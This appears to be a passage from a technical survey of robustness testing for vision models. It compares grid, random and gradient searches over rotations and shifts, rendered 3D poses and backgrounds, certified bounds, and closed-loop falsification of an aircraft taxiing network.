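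The gradient attack needs white-box access. Rotation, shifting and interpolation are all differentiable, so the attack can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta u$, $\delta v$ and $\theta$ and adjust them to increase the loss. It started from one random setting and took 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range, enough to cross the whole range twice. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward one, the attack uses the equivalent of 400 forward passes per image, roughly half as many as the grid search and 40 times as many as worst-of-10.

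### Accuracy under each search

The table gives the percentage of test images that the network still classified correctly. The "augmented" networks were trained with random rotations and shifts from the same range. The second column is the accuracy after a single random transformation, with no search.

| Network | Unmodified | One random | Gradient | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
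| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |

On the standard ImageNet network, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random transformation. On CIFAR-10, they lowered it slightly less. The gradient clearly helped only on MNIST, and even there, trying ten random transformations lowered accuracy more.

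The augmented ImageNet network shows how badly this could mislead a tester. Its accuracy under the gradient attack was 66.05%, practically the same as on unmodified images, so a tester who ran only that attack would have concluded that augmentation had solved the problem. Grid search halved its accuracy to 32.90%, only 1.5 points above the standard network's, and augmentation had lowered accuracy on unmodified photographs by ten points.

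Ten random draws also fell well short of the grid, because they often miss failures that occur at only a few settings. They have an 89% chance of finding a failure in an image that fails at 20% of the settings, but only about a 10% chance if the image fails at 1%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images failed at only a small share of the grid points, though a significant fraction failed at a fifth or more.

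They also ran the grid over shifts alone and over rotations alone. On the standard ImageNet network, accuracy fell to 60.42% with shifts, 44.98% with rotations and 31.42% with both. Testing shifts and rotations separately would have required far fewer evaluations (25 shifts and 31 angles) but would have overstated the network's robustness.

### Why the gradient gets stuck

For a few images, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and the sideways shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the network's answer. An attack that always goes uphill climbs the nearest peak and stays there. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the derivative is close to zero and gives the attack almost no information about which way to move.

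For a given photograph, the angles that fooled the ImageNet networks also fell into several separate ranges, with correct answers in between. A network might be wrong at 8 and 14 degrees, for example, but right at 10 and 12. This doesn't hinder grid search, because it tries every angle on its list regardless of the result at the previous one.

Pixel attacks seem to avoid the problem, since Mądry and colleagues' random restarts all ended at similar losses, whichever peak they reached. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that rotations and shifts differ because they have so few parameters. An attack on pixels can leave a low peak if the loss rises in any of 268,203 directions, while an attack on three parameters has far fewer directions to try.

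The size of the steps probably matters as well. A derivative predicts the effect of a small change, and a pixel attack changes each pixel value only slightly. But even a small rotation can change pixel values a lot. Rotating a 299-pixel image by 2 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 5 pixels, which can turn a bright pixel dark, so the slope of the loss at one angle may not predict the loss 2 degrees away well.

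Gradient attacks can also fail in pixel space when the permitted changes are large, which supports this explanation. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that alter only a few pixels but may set those to any value. It reports that the usual gradient attack fails in some cases because a full change to a pixel is too large for the linear approximation to hold, while random search fails in others because it ignores the gradient even where it is informative. Its method uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to change and in which direction, then computes the actual loss to decide whether to keep each change. On CIFAR-10, it ran 3.7 to 5 times faster than the attacks in the standard test suite.

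A similar hybrid would be easy to build for rotations and shifts, for example by scoring a few dozen random settings and following the gradient from the worst of them. The 2019 results don't show how well that would work, because each gradient attack had a single starting point, but they do show that one long gradient search is a poor use of 400 passes. The same caution applies to gradient search over the pose of a three-dimensional object.

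When an attack makes small changes to every pixel, however, gradients remain extremely effective, and no grid could replace them. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that such an attack cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model trained on images with captions, from 85.12% to 0.87%. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models by changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and succeeded more than 79% of the time.

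The choice of search also matters when developers train a network on its own worst cases, because they must repeatedly find a bad transformation for every training image. A full grid search would make training hundreds of times slower, and the gradient attack misses too many of them. Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 instead, which made training about six times slower. This training raised the ImageNet network's accuracy under the grid search from 31.42% to 52.76% without lowering its accuracy on unmodified images. Taking a majority vote over the network's predictions on several randomly transformed copies of each input brought the best result to 56%.

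### Failures between the grid points

The grid also leaves gaps between its points, which are 2 degrees apart in angle and, in shift, 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. Adding points can only reveal more failures, so 31.42% is an upper limit on the network's accuracy at its worst setting, and the number of failures found is a lower limit on the total.

Twelve pixels is a wide gap. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a fixed one-pixel change, chosen without any search, altered the answers of then-current networks about 30% of the time. One cause is that many networks shrink the image in stages by keeping only every second value, so a one-pixel shift changes which values are kept.

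Even a grid that includes every whole-pixel shift can miss failures. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested a network designed so that whole-pixel shifts don't change its predictions. Its accuracy was 68.4% both on unmodified images and at the worst whole-pixel shift, but fell to 62.9% at the worst shift on a half-pixel grid. Objects don't move in whole pixels, so a tester who used only the coarser grid would have missed a real weakness. The paper's own network, which is designed to handle fractional shifts, fell from 70.5% on unmodified images to 69.5% at the worst shift on the half-pixel grid.

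The number of points needed depends on what the tester is measuring. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of JPEG compression and measured how widely CLIP's internal representation of an image spread. Five evenly spaced settings gave nearly the full spread, while random sampling needed about 20. But spread depends on the most extreme representations, and an evenly spaced sample always includes both ends of the range, including the heaviest compression, which is likely to have the largest effect. Five rotation angles would be far too few to find misclassifications scattered across the range.

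Another way to deal with the gaps is to prove that nothing goes wrong inside them. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, do this for one kind of transformation at a time. They divide the range of angles into short intervals. Within each interval, they compute two straight lines for every pixel that enclose its value at all angles:

$$\underline{A}\,\theta + \underline{B} \;\le\; g_x(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{A}\,\theta + \overline{B},$$

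where $g_x(\theta)$ is the image $x$ rotated by $\theta$. They first fit the lines to a few sampled angles. Then they calculate how fast the pixel's value could possibly change between samples and move the lines apart by enough to cover it. Finally, they pass these bounds through the network. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no angle in the interval can produce an error.

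The method gives an upper limit on how many images can fail, whereas grid search gives a lower one. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, one network classified 74 correctly without rotation, and Cohen and colleagues could certify 65 of these for all rotations up to 10 degrees. At most nine of the 74 can fail, and the network may classify some of those nine correctly at every such rotation, with the bounds too loose to prove it. The proof took 7.6 seconds per image, or 1.9 with fewer samples, against 40 minutes for an earlier method of the same precision. But the networks are still small. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, one network classified 26% of the images correctly, and the method could certify half of those for rotations up to 5 degrees. Cohen and colleagues want to apply the method to runway detection for aircraft, but they have not yet extended it from classifying images to locating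 objects in them.

Proofs and grids both depend on how the software produces the rotated image. A rotation can push part of an object out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated their tests with every image on a larger black canvas, where nothing is lost. Networks retrained on these images did no better overall. Their accuracy under the grid search was 15.38% on ImageNet and 6.55% on CIFAR-10, so missing content was not the main cause of the errors. How the software fills the empty border did matter, because networks trained with black borders and tested with mirrored ones, or the other way round, lost a significant amount of accuracy. A tilted camera produces neither kind of border, so these percentages don't transfer directly to a camera on a vehicle.

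### Pixel attacks and spatial search expose different weaknesses

Developers often make a network resistant to pixel attacks by training it on attacked images. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this training also helps against rotations and shifts.

| Network | Unmodified | Gradient | Grid | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 79.84 | 26.02 | 89.80 | 70.98 |
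| MNIST, trained on pixel attacks | 98.65 | 81.23 | 1.20 | 34.13 | 72.03 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 62.69 | 2.80 | 66.17 | 24.71 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on pixel attacks | 80.21 | 33.24 | 6.02 | 59.02 | 20.98 |

On MNIST, training against pixel attacks cut accuracy under the full grid from 26.02% to 1.20%. Nearly all of the drop came from shifts. With rotations alone, the pixel-trained network did slightly better than the standard one. Testing with only the gradient attack would have missed the drop, because under that attack the pixel-trained network was more accurate than the standard one, at 81.23% against 79.84%.

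The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. Accuracy under the full grid rose from 2.80% to 6.02%, but accuracy on unmodified images fell by 12 points, and the network did worse under shifts alone and under rotations alone. This looks more like two unrelated weaknesses than a strict trade-off. When Engstrom and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which also suggests that each attack exploits a weakness the other doesn't.

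In at least one simple case, there is a strict trade-off between robustness to small noise and robustness to small rotations and shifts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) analyses a task with two classes in which one pixel is a strong clue to the right answer and all the others are weak ones. Small noise on every pixel can reverse the weak clues, so a classifier that resists noise has to rely on the strong one. But a small rotation or shift can move the strong pixel to any of, say, 49 positions, and a classifier that relies on its original position will miss it. A classifier that ignores positions and adds up all the pixels is robust to the shift but not to the noise. The paper proves that no classifier can do well against both. Real images offer many more clues, so the proof explains how a conflict can arise but doesn't establish that every network has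 one.

Later tests with camera movements point the same way. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tried to prove that standard benchmark networks, some of them trained on pixel attacks, keep their answers when the camera turns by up to 5 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the proof succeeded in 69% of cases for a sideways tilt (roll), 10% for an upward or downward tilt (pitch) and 7% for a turn to the side (yaw). It never succeeded for networks that classify traffic signs. A failed proof doesn't show that a network answers wrongly, and the verifier ran out of time 178 times on the traffic signs. Still, the difference between roll and pitch is a reason not to assume that a network that passes a test of flat rotations is safe against other camera angles.

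### The same changes on newer models

Much larger training sets have not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in models such as OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. They simulated a slight turn of the camera, so new content entered at one edge. Many other tests use a wrap-around shift, in which pixels that leave one side reappear on the other. Networks built to withstand wrap-around shifts still failed 11% of the time under realistic shifts.

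This may explain why other results look better. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a wrap-around shift lowered DINOv2's score for labelling every pixel only from 0.762 to 0.760, while a quarter turn lowered it to 0.456. That score is also an average over many images, so improvements on some can offset failures on others. A model designed to resist shifts can still fail on rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a design that averages features over the whole image, so their position no longer matters. It resisted shifts well, but its accuracy still fell steadily as the rotation increased from 0 to 20 degrees.

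Vision-language models change their answers too. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered yes, but changed its answer to no when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. On a larger set of questions, they tried eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. Each changed GPT-4o's answer for 8% of images on average, and 19% of images were affected by at least one shift. If each shift had affected an independent random 8% of images, the total would have been about 49%, so the failures cluster in a minority of fragile images. Fragility also helps identify answers that are more likely to be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of the original questions correctly, but 88% of those for which no visual change altered its answer.

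Rotating an image can correct a model's answer as well as introduce a mistake. Wani and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-VL-2B two rotated versions of each of about 3,500 images, and 12% of its answers changed. In 390 cases a right answer became wrong, and in 262 a wrong answer became right, so accuracy fell by less than two points. A tester who compared only average accuracy would have missed most of these changes. Larger models were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable. Across a set of changes that also included cropping and text written over the picture, the answer changed at least once for 38% of images with the 2-billion-parameter model and 48% with the 4-billion-parameter model.

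The content of the image can matter as much as the angle. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2, since superseded, recognised 99% of the rotated photographs, 85% of the rotated sketches and only 53% of the rotated letters in Times New Roman. The photographs and sketches were turned by multiples of 90 degrees and the letters by 10 to 90, so the result for letters is not strictly comparable with the other two. But the drop from photographs to sketches, at the same angles, shows that a sweep over angles on photographs alone would have missed most of this model's failures to recognise rotation.

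## Familiar objects in unusual poses and surroundings

When an object turns, some of its surfaces disappear and others come into view. Rotating a photograph of the object can't reveal these new surfaces because the photograph doesn't show them. Testing a classifier on such changes requires a three-dimensional model of the object and a renderer, the kind of software that draws scenes in video games.

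### A scene as a list of numbers

A renderer computes an image from a numerical description of a scene. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, divide this description into five parts, so that the image is

$$\gamma(V, T, B, C, L).$$

$V$ is the object's shape, given as the corner points of thousands of small triangles. $T$ is the texture, a picture that covers the triangles. $B$ is the background, $C$ the camera and $L$ the lighting. A tester can change any of these without changing the others, which is hard to do with photographs.

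Alcorn and colleagues mostly varied the object's pose, which has six parameters. Three are the angles of yaw, pitch and roll, this time of the object instead of the camera. The other three move it sideways, vertically, and towards or away from the camera. Each corner point $v$ moves to

$$v' = R_y R_p R_r\, v + t,$$

where the three matrices $R$ carry out the rotations and $t$ is the shift. The renderer then finds the triangle nearest to the camera at each pixel and colours the pixel to match.

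### Thirty objects at random poses

The team bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic: 20 vehicles and 10 other objects found in or near traffic, such as a park bench and a traffic light. They tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet. To check the renders, they first showed it 36 ordinary upright views of each object. It labelled 83.23% of these correctly, compared with 77.45% of real ImageNet photographs, so the renders' artificial look was not a serious obstacle.

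They then drew a million random poses per object under each of three lighting settings. For the median object, the classifier labelled only 3.09% of the images correctly. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella. It was low in bright, medium and dim light.

The error rate of about 97% depends on how the poses were sampled. The random depths spanned 28 units, while the camera in the ordinary views was 4 to 8 units away, so many random scenes must have shown the object very small. Most of the correct answers came from poses close to the camera. The error rate therefore reflects both strange angles and small objects.

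In a second test, the team took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and resampled one parameter at a time. A new sideways position caused an error in 42% of cases, a new height in 49%, a new yaw in 69%, a new depth or roll in 81%, and a new pitch in 83%. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw. Since they tried only 100 values of each parameter per pose, even smaller rotations might also have caused errors.

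The classifier did much better on balls, mislabelling three soccer balls in only 4% to 5% of random poses. It mislabelled a volleyball and a ping-pong ball nearly half the time, but often chose a sensible label such as "golf ball". A ball looks much the same from every side, so these results fit the idea that unfamiliar views cause most of the errors on other objects. For a selection of failing poses, the team searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same kind of object and found nothing similar. Such poses are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike those the model was trained on.

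### Do other models fail on the same poses?

Alcorn and colleagues next took poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and tested three other models on them, including two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet got 99.9% of the poses wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong (both figures are medians over the objects). These error rates are little evidence that failures transfer from one model to another, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of entirely random poses of the same objects. When the classifiers were wrong, they usually chose a different label from Inception-v3. The wrong labels matched in 10.1% of cases for AlexNet and 27.7% for ResNet-50.

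The third model, YOLOv3, provides better evidence. It is an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, and its labels covered 13 of the 30 objects. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but on 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence. Both models therefore fail on many of the same poses, although part of the overlap may come from objects that are too small to recognise.

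### Searching for a particular mistake

The classifier mislabels 97% of random poses, so random sampling is enough to find a failure. The team therefore set the harder task of finding a pose that makes the classifier give a specific wrong label. For each object, they used its 50 most common wrong labels as targets and made 50 attempts at each, with 100 steps per attempt.

Every attempt began with ten random poses at each of 30 depths, 300 in all, and kept the one that gave the target label the highest probability. From there, the three methods differed. Random search went on drawing poses within the most promising range of depths. The second method estimated the gradient by finite differences: it nudged each parameter $w_i$ slightly up and slightly down, rendered both scenes, and compared the losses,

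$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001.$$

The third method computed the gradient by backpropagating through a differentiable renderer.

| Search after the random start | Attempts that reached the target label (median) | Highest confidence in the target (median) |
|---|---|---|
| More random poses | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite-difference gradients | 92% | 0.41 |
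| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Gradients helped here, although they had barely worked on rotations of flat images. One likely reason is that each search began at the best of 300 poses instead of at a single random setting. The task also suits gradients better because a particular wrong label may occur only in a small part of the pose space. A gradient search that comes close to that part can move the last few degrees, while a random search may land far away on its next draw.

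The finite-difference method also used many more images than random search. It represented each angle by its cosine and sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as neighbours. This brought the total to nine parameters, which required 18 renders per step, while random search needs only one. The experiment gave the methods equal numbers of steps, so it doesn't show which one finds more failures for the same amount of rendering.

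The differentiable renderer did worse because its gradients were noisy. In an ordinary renderer, a pixel's colour jumps when the edge of a triangle crosses it, and a jump has no useful derivative, so the differentiable renderer replaces the jumps with smooth approximations. Finite differences avoid this approximation by measuring how the loss changes in the actual images. The 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures because the lighting and image quality also differed. The result comes from one early differentiable renderer, and a better one might do well.

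### Poses that hardly anyone sees

Random sampling gives an upside-down bus the same weight as an upright one. The 3.09% is an average over poses that a driver may never see, so it doesn't estimate accuracy on the road.

Alcorn and colleagues showed that strange poses occur in real photographs and cause errors. They collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each object, and rendered their own 3D models in matching poses. The classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs unlike those in ImageNet, such as one of an overturned vehicle. But it correctly labelled about 45% of the renders that matched ordinary-looking photographs, so something other than the pose had probably caused the original mistake in those cases. The team also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and found odd angles at which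 the classifier failed to recognise them.

These photographs show that such failures exist, but not how common they are, because the team selected them for being mislabelled. The 98.3% is also hard to interpret because nearly all random renders fail. A more useful check used 56 pairs of photographs and renders in matching poses that were not selected for failure. The classifier gave both images the same top label in 71% of pairs. To estimate a failure rate for real traffic, a tester would still have to weight each pose by how often it occurs there.

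Training on the failures did not solve the problem. The team retrained AlexNet with 1,300 misclassified images of each of 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects of the same kinds it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned those particular objects. It may also have learned to associate a plain grey background with them.

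### Failures close to correct answers

If unfamiliar poses cause the errors, training on every pose should remove them. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera and light settings evenly from fixed ranges that included upside-down views. They trained several networks on these images and then searched for failures within the same ranges, so no error could be due to a viewpoint outside the training data.

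The camera has ten parameters: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for which way is up, and one for the width of its view. The search method, CMA-Search, starts from camera settings $\mu$ at which the network is right. It draws a batch of nearby settings from a bell-shaped cloud,

$$x_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, C), \qquad j = 1, \dots, \lambda,$$

and renders and classifies each one. If the network gets any of them wrong, the search stops. Otherwise it ranks the settings by the network's confidence in the correct label, moves $\mu$ towards those with the lowest confidence, and adjusts $C$, which controls how far the cloud extends in each direction. Suppose the network was least confident when the camera moved up and to the left. The next cloud will be centred further up and to the left, and will stretch along that line. The search gives up after 15 rounds.

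This kind of algorithm is called an evolution strategy because each batch descends from the most successful members of the last one. It only needs to rank the members of each batch, so it doesn't require gradients. Madan and colleagues had tried gradient descent through a differentiable renderer and found that it performed poorly with so few parameters.

CMA-Search started from images that the network ResNet-18 labelled correctly. In 71% of cases, it found a nearby camera setting that caused an error, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. When it changed the light instead, it found an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. The table compares networks, including two designed to resist image shifts and ViT, which uses the transformer design common in newer models.

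| Network | Accuracy on random views | Search finds an error by moving the camera | Search finds an error by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The first column makes the 71% less surprising. ResNet-18 was already wrong on a quarter of random views, and the errors were spread across the whole range of camera positions with no clear pattern, so a correct view will often have a wrong one nearby. Moving the camera succeeded more often on networks that made more errors on random views. Random testing would have shown that all these networks were unreliable, but not how small a movement separates a right answer from a wrong one, because it doesn't deliberately compare neighbouring views.

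Random testing missed almost all the failures in a simpler experiment by the same team, which used lists of 20, 100 or 500 numbers instead of images. In one class, every number lay between −10 and 10, and in the other, between 20 and 40. The networks scored over 99% on random test points. But unless the training set was extremely large, CMA-Search found an error near practically every correctly classified point.

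The errors lay in a band along the edge of each class, where random points almost never fall. With 20 parameters, a region that covers a quarter of each one's range fills about a trillionth of the space. A search can reach the band in steps by following the drop in the network's confidence. The search still succeeded every time after 20,000 of these failures were added to 100,000 training points.

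### Backgrounds, zoom and a mug of coffee

The experiments so far used plain backgrounds. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that also varies an object's surroundings. A user supplies three-dimensional objects and environments and chooses which "controls" to vary, such as pose, zoom, texture or time of day. A search policy, such as grid search, determines which combinations the system renders, and the system records the model's output for each.

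They tested ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, on objects from 16 classes against 20 backgrounds. Average accuracy was five times as high in a factory yard as on a grey pier. They then rendered a coffee mug in all 408 of their environments. The classifier did best in front of skies, fields and mountains and worst in front of indoor scenes, cities and buildings. A classifier that used the surroundings as a clue should have done best indoors, where people keep mugs. Clutter seems to explain the result, since accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges.

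Some failures appeared only when two conditions coincided. The classifier was generally very accurate on an orange at a zoom factor of two, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. An average over many backgrounds would hide this failure. With 20 backgrounds, complete failure on one lowers the average accuracy at that zoom by at most five percentage points. A tester who varied the zoom on one background, and then the background at one zoom, could also miss it.

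Texture mattered even more than background. When the team covered eight objects with animal skins, such as zebra or crocodile, accuracy fell by 90–95% on images that the classifier had previously got right. The classifier's labels usually matched the skin better than the shape.

The most detailed investigation began with a heatmap of the mug. The software recorded which parts of the surface were visible in each image, so the team could colour each part by the classifier's accuracy when that part was in view. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was visible. This correlation did not show that seeing the inside caused the errors, because the inside is visible from above and the angle itself might have been the problem.

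Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contained coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied partly on the coffee to recognise them. To test this, they wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, so that the contents could change while the viewpoint stayed the same. They then ran a grid search over the mixtures, using only viewpoints from which the inside of the mug was visible.

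The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. More water made "bucket" more likely, and more milk made "cup" or "pill bottle" more likely. This supports the hypothesis, but the mug was a difficult object. The classifier recognised it only 13.4% of the time even when it was empty and in an easy pose on a white background, and an uncertain classifier will change its answer more readily. The change towards "coffee mug" when coffee was present is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the low agreement across liquids.

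The investigation combined expert knowledge with a sweep. The heatmap showed where the classifier did badly, but a person had to look at the training photographs and come up with the hypothesis about coffee. Testing that hypothesis took one of the researchers less than a day.

### Recreating the failures in a real room

To test whether such failures were caused only by the renderer, Leclerc and colleagues physically recreated some of them in a studio room, using objects for which they had three-dimensional models. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They arranged the real objects to match, using a phone app they had written to line up the view, and photographed them.

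The classifier was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. This is stronger evidence than the 98.3% from the earlier study, because half of the scenes were successes, so unrelated results would have agreed only about half the time. Agreement was higher for objects such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for a metal hammer or drill, whose reflections are hard to render. The test covered only one room, so agreement might be lower for outdoor scenes with rain or low sun.

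### Tracing the edge of a failure region

A tester can plot a failure region when there are two or three parameters, but not when there are dozens. In *PoseExaminer*, Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023) tested models that estimate a person's posture and body shape from an image. A pose in their tests had 63 parameters, the angles of 21 joints, which is far too many for a grid.

The search has two stages. First, 320 search programs look for postures that cause large errors. Each is rewarded for staying away from the others so that they find different failures, and a separate model of human movement keeps the postures realistic. Each program that succeeds then builds a box around its failure, with an upper and lower limit for every joint angle. To enlarge the box, it moves a limit slightly outwards, samples postures from the added region, and keeps the change only if every sampled posture is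 physically possible and still produces an average joint error above 90 millimetres.

PARE, the most robust of the four models tested, failed for 75.3% of the search programs. When Liu and colleagues sampled new postures inside each model's boxes, at most 1.3% had errors below the failure threshold. A box can still miss parts of a failure region that has a more complicated shape.

Training on the failures found by the search worked better than it had for Alcorn and colleagues, and improved PARE on both rendered and real images. It reduced the model's average error on real images of dancers from 99.15 to 87.44 millimetres, while training on the same number of random postures reduced it only to 95.10.

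### Unusual viewpoints for newer models

Newer models name objects in strange poses much better than Inception-v3 did. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) cite a failure rate of 14.5% on random poses for EfficientNet, a later and much larger classifier. They gave people and models a choice of two labels for each of 147 images of rotated and upright objects. EfficientNet had misclassified about half of the rotated images.

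| Viewer | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Viewers with enough time could recognise nearly every object, which also shows that the labels were fair. All the models in the table are now old, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had already come close to human accuracy.

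A targeted search finds harder cases than random rotation does. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of evolution strategy as CMA-Search, but started from a single photograph. A generative model fills in the sides of the object that the photograph doesn't show, and the search then varies the object's rotation, position and size. The search alone often produced distorted images, so the team added a second model that scores how natural each image looks. GPT-4o's performance at captioning images and answering questions about them fell by nearly 50% on the resulting images, and the team reproduced some of the failures with physical objects.

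Naming a rotated object is also easier than working out how it has turned. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models two views of the same product on a turntable. GPT-5.4, since superseded, was right 97.9% of the time about whether the product had turned, but only 53.1% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large. People were right 88.9% of the time on the second question, and guessing would score 33.3%. When asked for the exact angle, three open models that Wang and colleagues examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees over 90% of the time, even without seeing the images.

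Recognising a place from a new angle is difficult too. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna matched every scene when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31% when it moved by 45 degrees or more, where guessing would give 25%. The difficulty also depended on how similar the wrong options were to the right one. When they were less similar, Luna's score rose to 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39% to 85%. A test with only these easier options would have made Gemini look fairly robust.

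*Every9D-22M* (2026), a large collection of everyday objects with known orientations, reports that existing datasets still favour the angles from which people normally photograph objects, a bias that Alcorn and colleagues suspected in training photographs. On its own test images, the best earlier models estimated orientation to within 30 degrees less than 50% of the time. Robots have a similar weakness when their cameras move. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which the success rate of models that control robots directly from camera images fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera's viewpoint changed, and attributes the drop to overfitting to the training viewpoints.

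## A runway-following network tested in three ways

When a network steers a vehicle, a wrong estimate may do no harm, because later ones correct it, or it may move the vehicle to a position where the network does even worse. Only a closed-loop test can show which happens.

Researchers have run many such tests on one task, steering an aircraft along the centreline of a runway at taxiing speed. A network takes a picture from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the centreline (the heading error). A simple controller converts these estimates into a steering command. The best-known network for the task is TaxiNet, an experimental prototype that Boeing developed for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Other groups have trained their own networks, some of which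 are also called TaxiNet.

### A blind test of Boeing's network

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of TaxiNet. Boeing gave a team at Berkeley the trained network without describing its training images, so the team could not target known gaps in them. After drawing its first conclusions, the team learned the training settings, trained its own copy and repeated the experiments, in case differences between the two teams' computers had affected the results. The conclusions held, and the published figures come from the second round.

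The testers used falsification, which means searching for conditions under which a system breaks a precisely stated requirement. Their tools were VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions and records the outcomes, and Scenic, a programming language for describing which scenes to test and how likely each should be. In each test, the flight simulator X-Plane set up the scene and rendered the camera's view while TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. The testers chose six parameters.

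| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centreline | up to 8 m on either side |
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting heading | up to 30 degrees on either side |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two-thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |

The Scenic program also contained some knowledge of weather and aircraft. It allowed rain only with clouds that can produce it. It also limited the starting positions to those from which the aircraft could reach the centreline within 10 seconds, so that no starting position made failure inevitable.

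The testers originally included parameters for a tyre mark on the runway and wrote a plug-in to draw it. Experiments showed that tyre marks had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, so the team removed the parameters, even though tyre marks are an obvious item for a hazard checklist.

Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many runs began further away, the testers relaxed it for those runs: the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end. A pass or fail says nothing about near misses, so VerifAI also computes a score called robustness. If $c(s)$ is the cross-track error at time $s$, the standard definition gives

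$$\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 10}\ \min_{t \le s \le 30}\ \big(1.5 - |c(s)|\big).$$

For each moment $t$ in the first 10 seconds, the inner part finds the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline from then on and subtracts it from 1.5 metres. The outer part takes the highest of these values. A score of 0.5 means the aircraft settled within a metre of the centreline, and a score of −30 means it strayed 31.5 metres away. The score lets a search algorithm measure whether it is getting closer to a failure.

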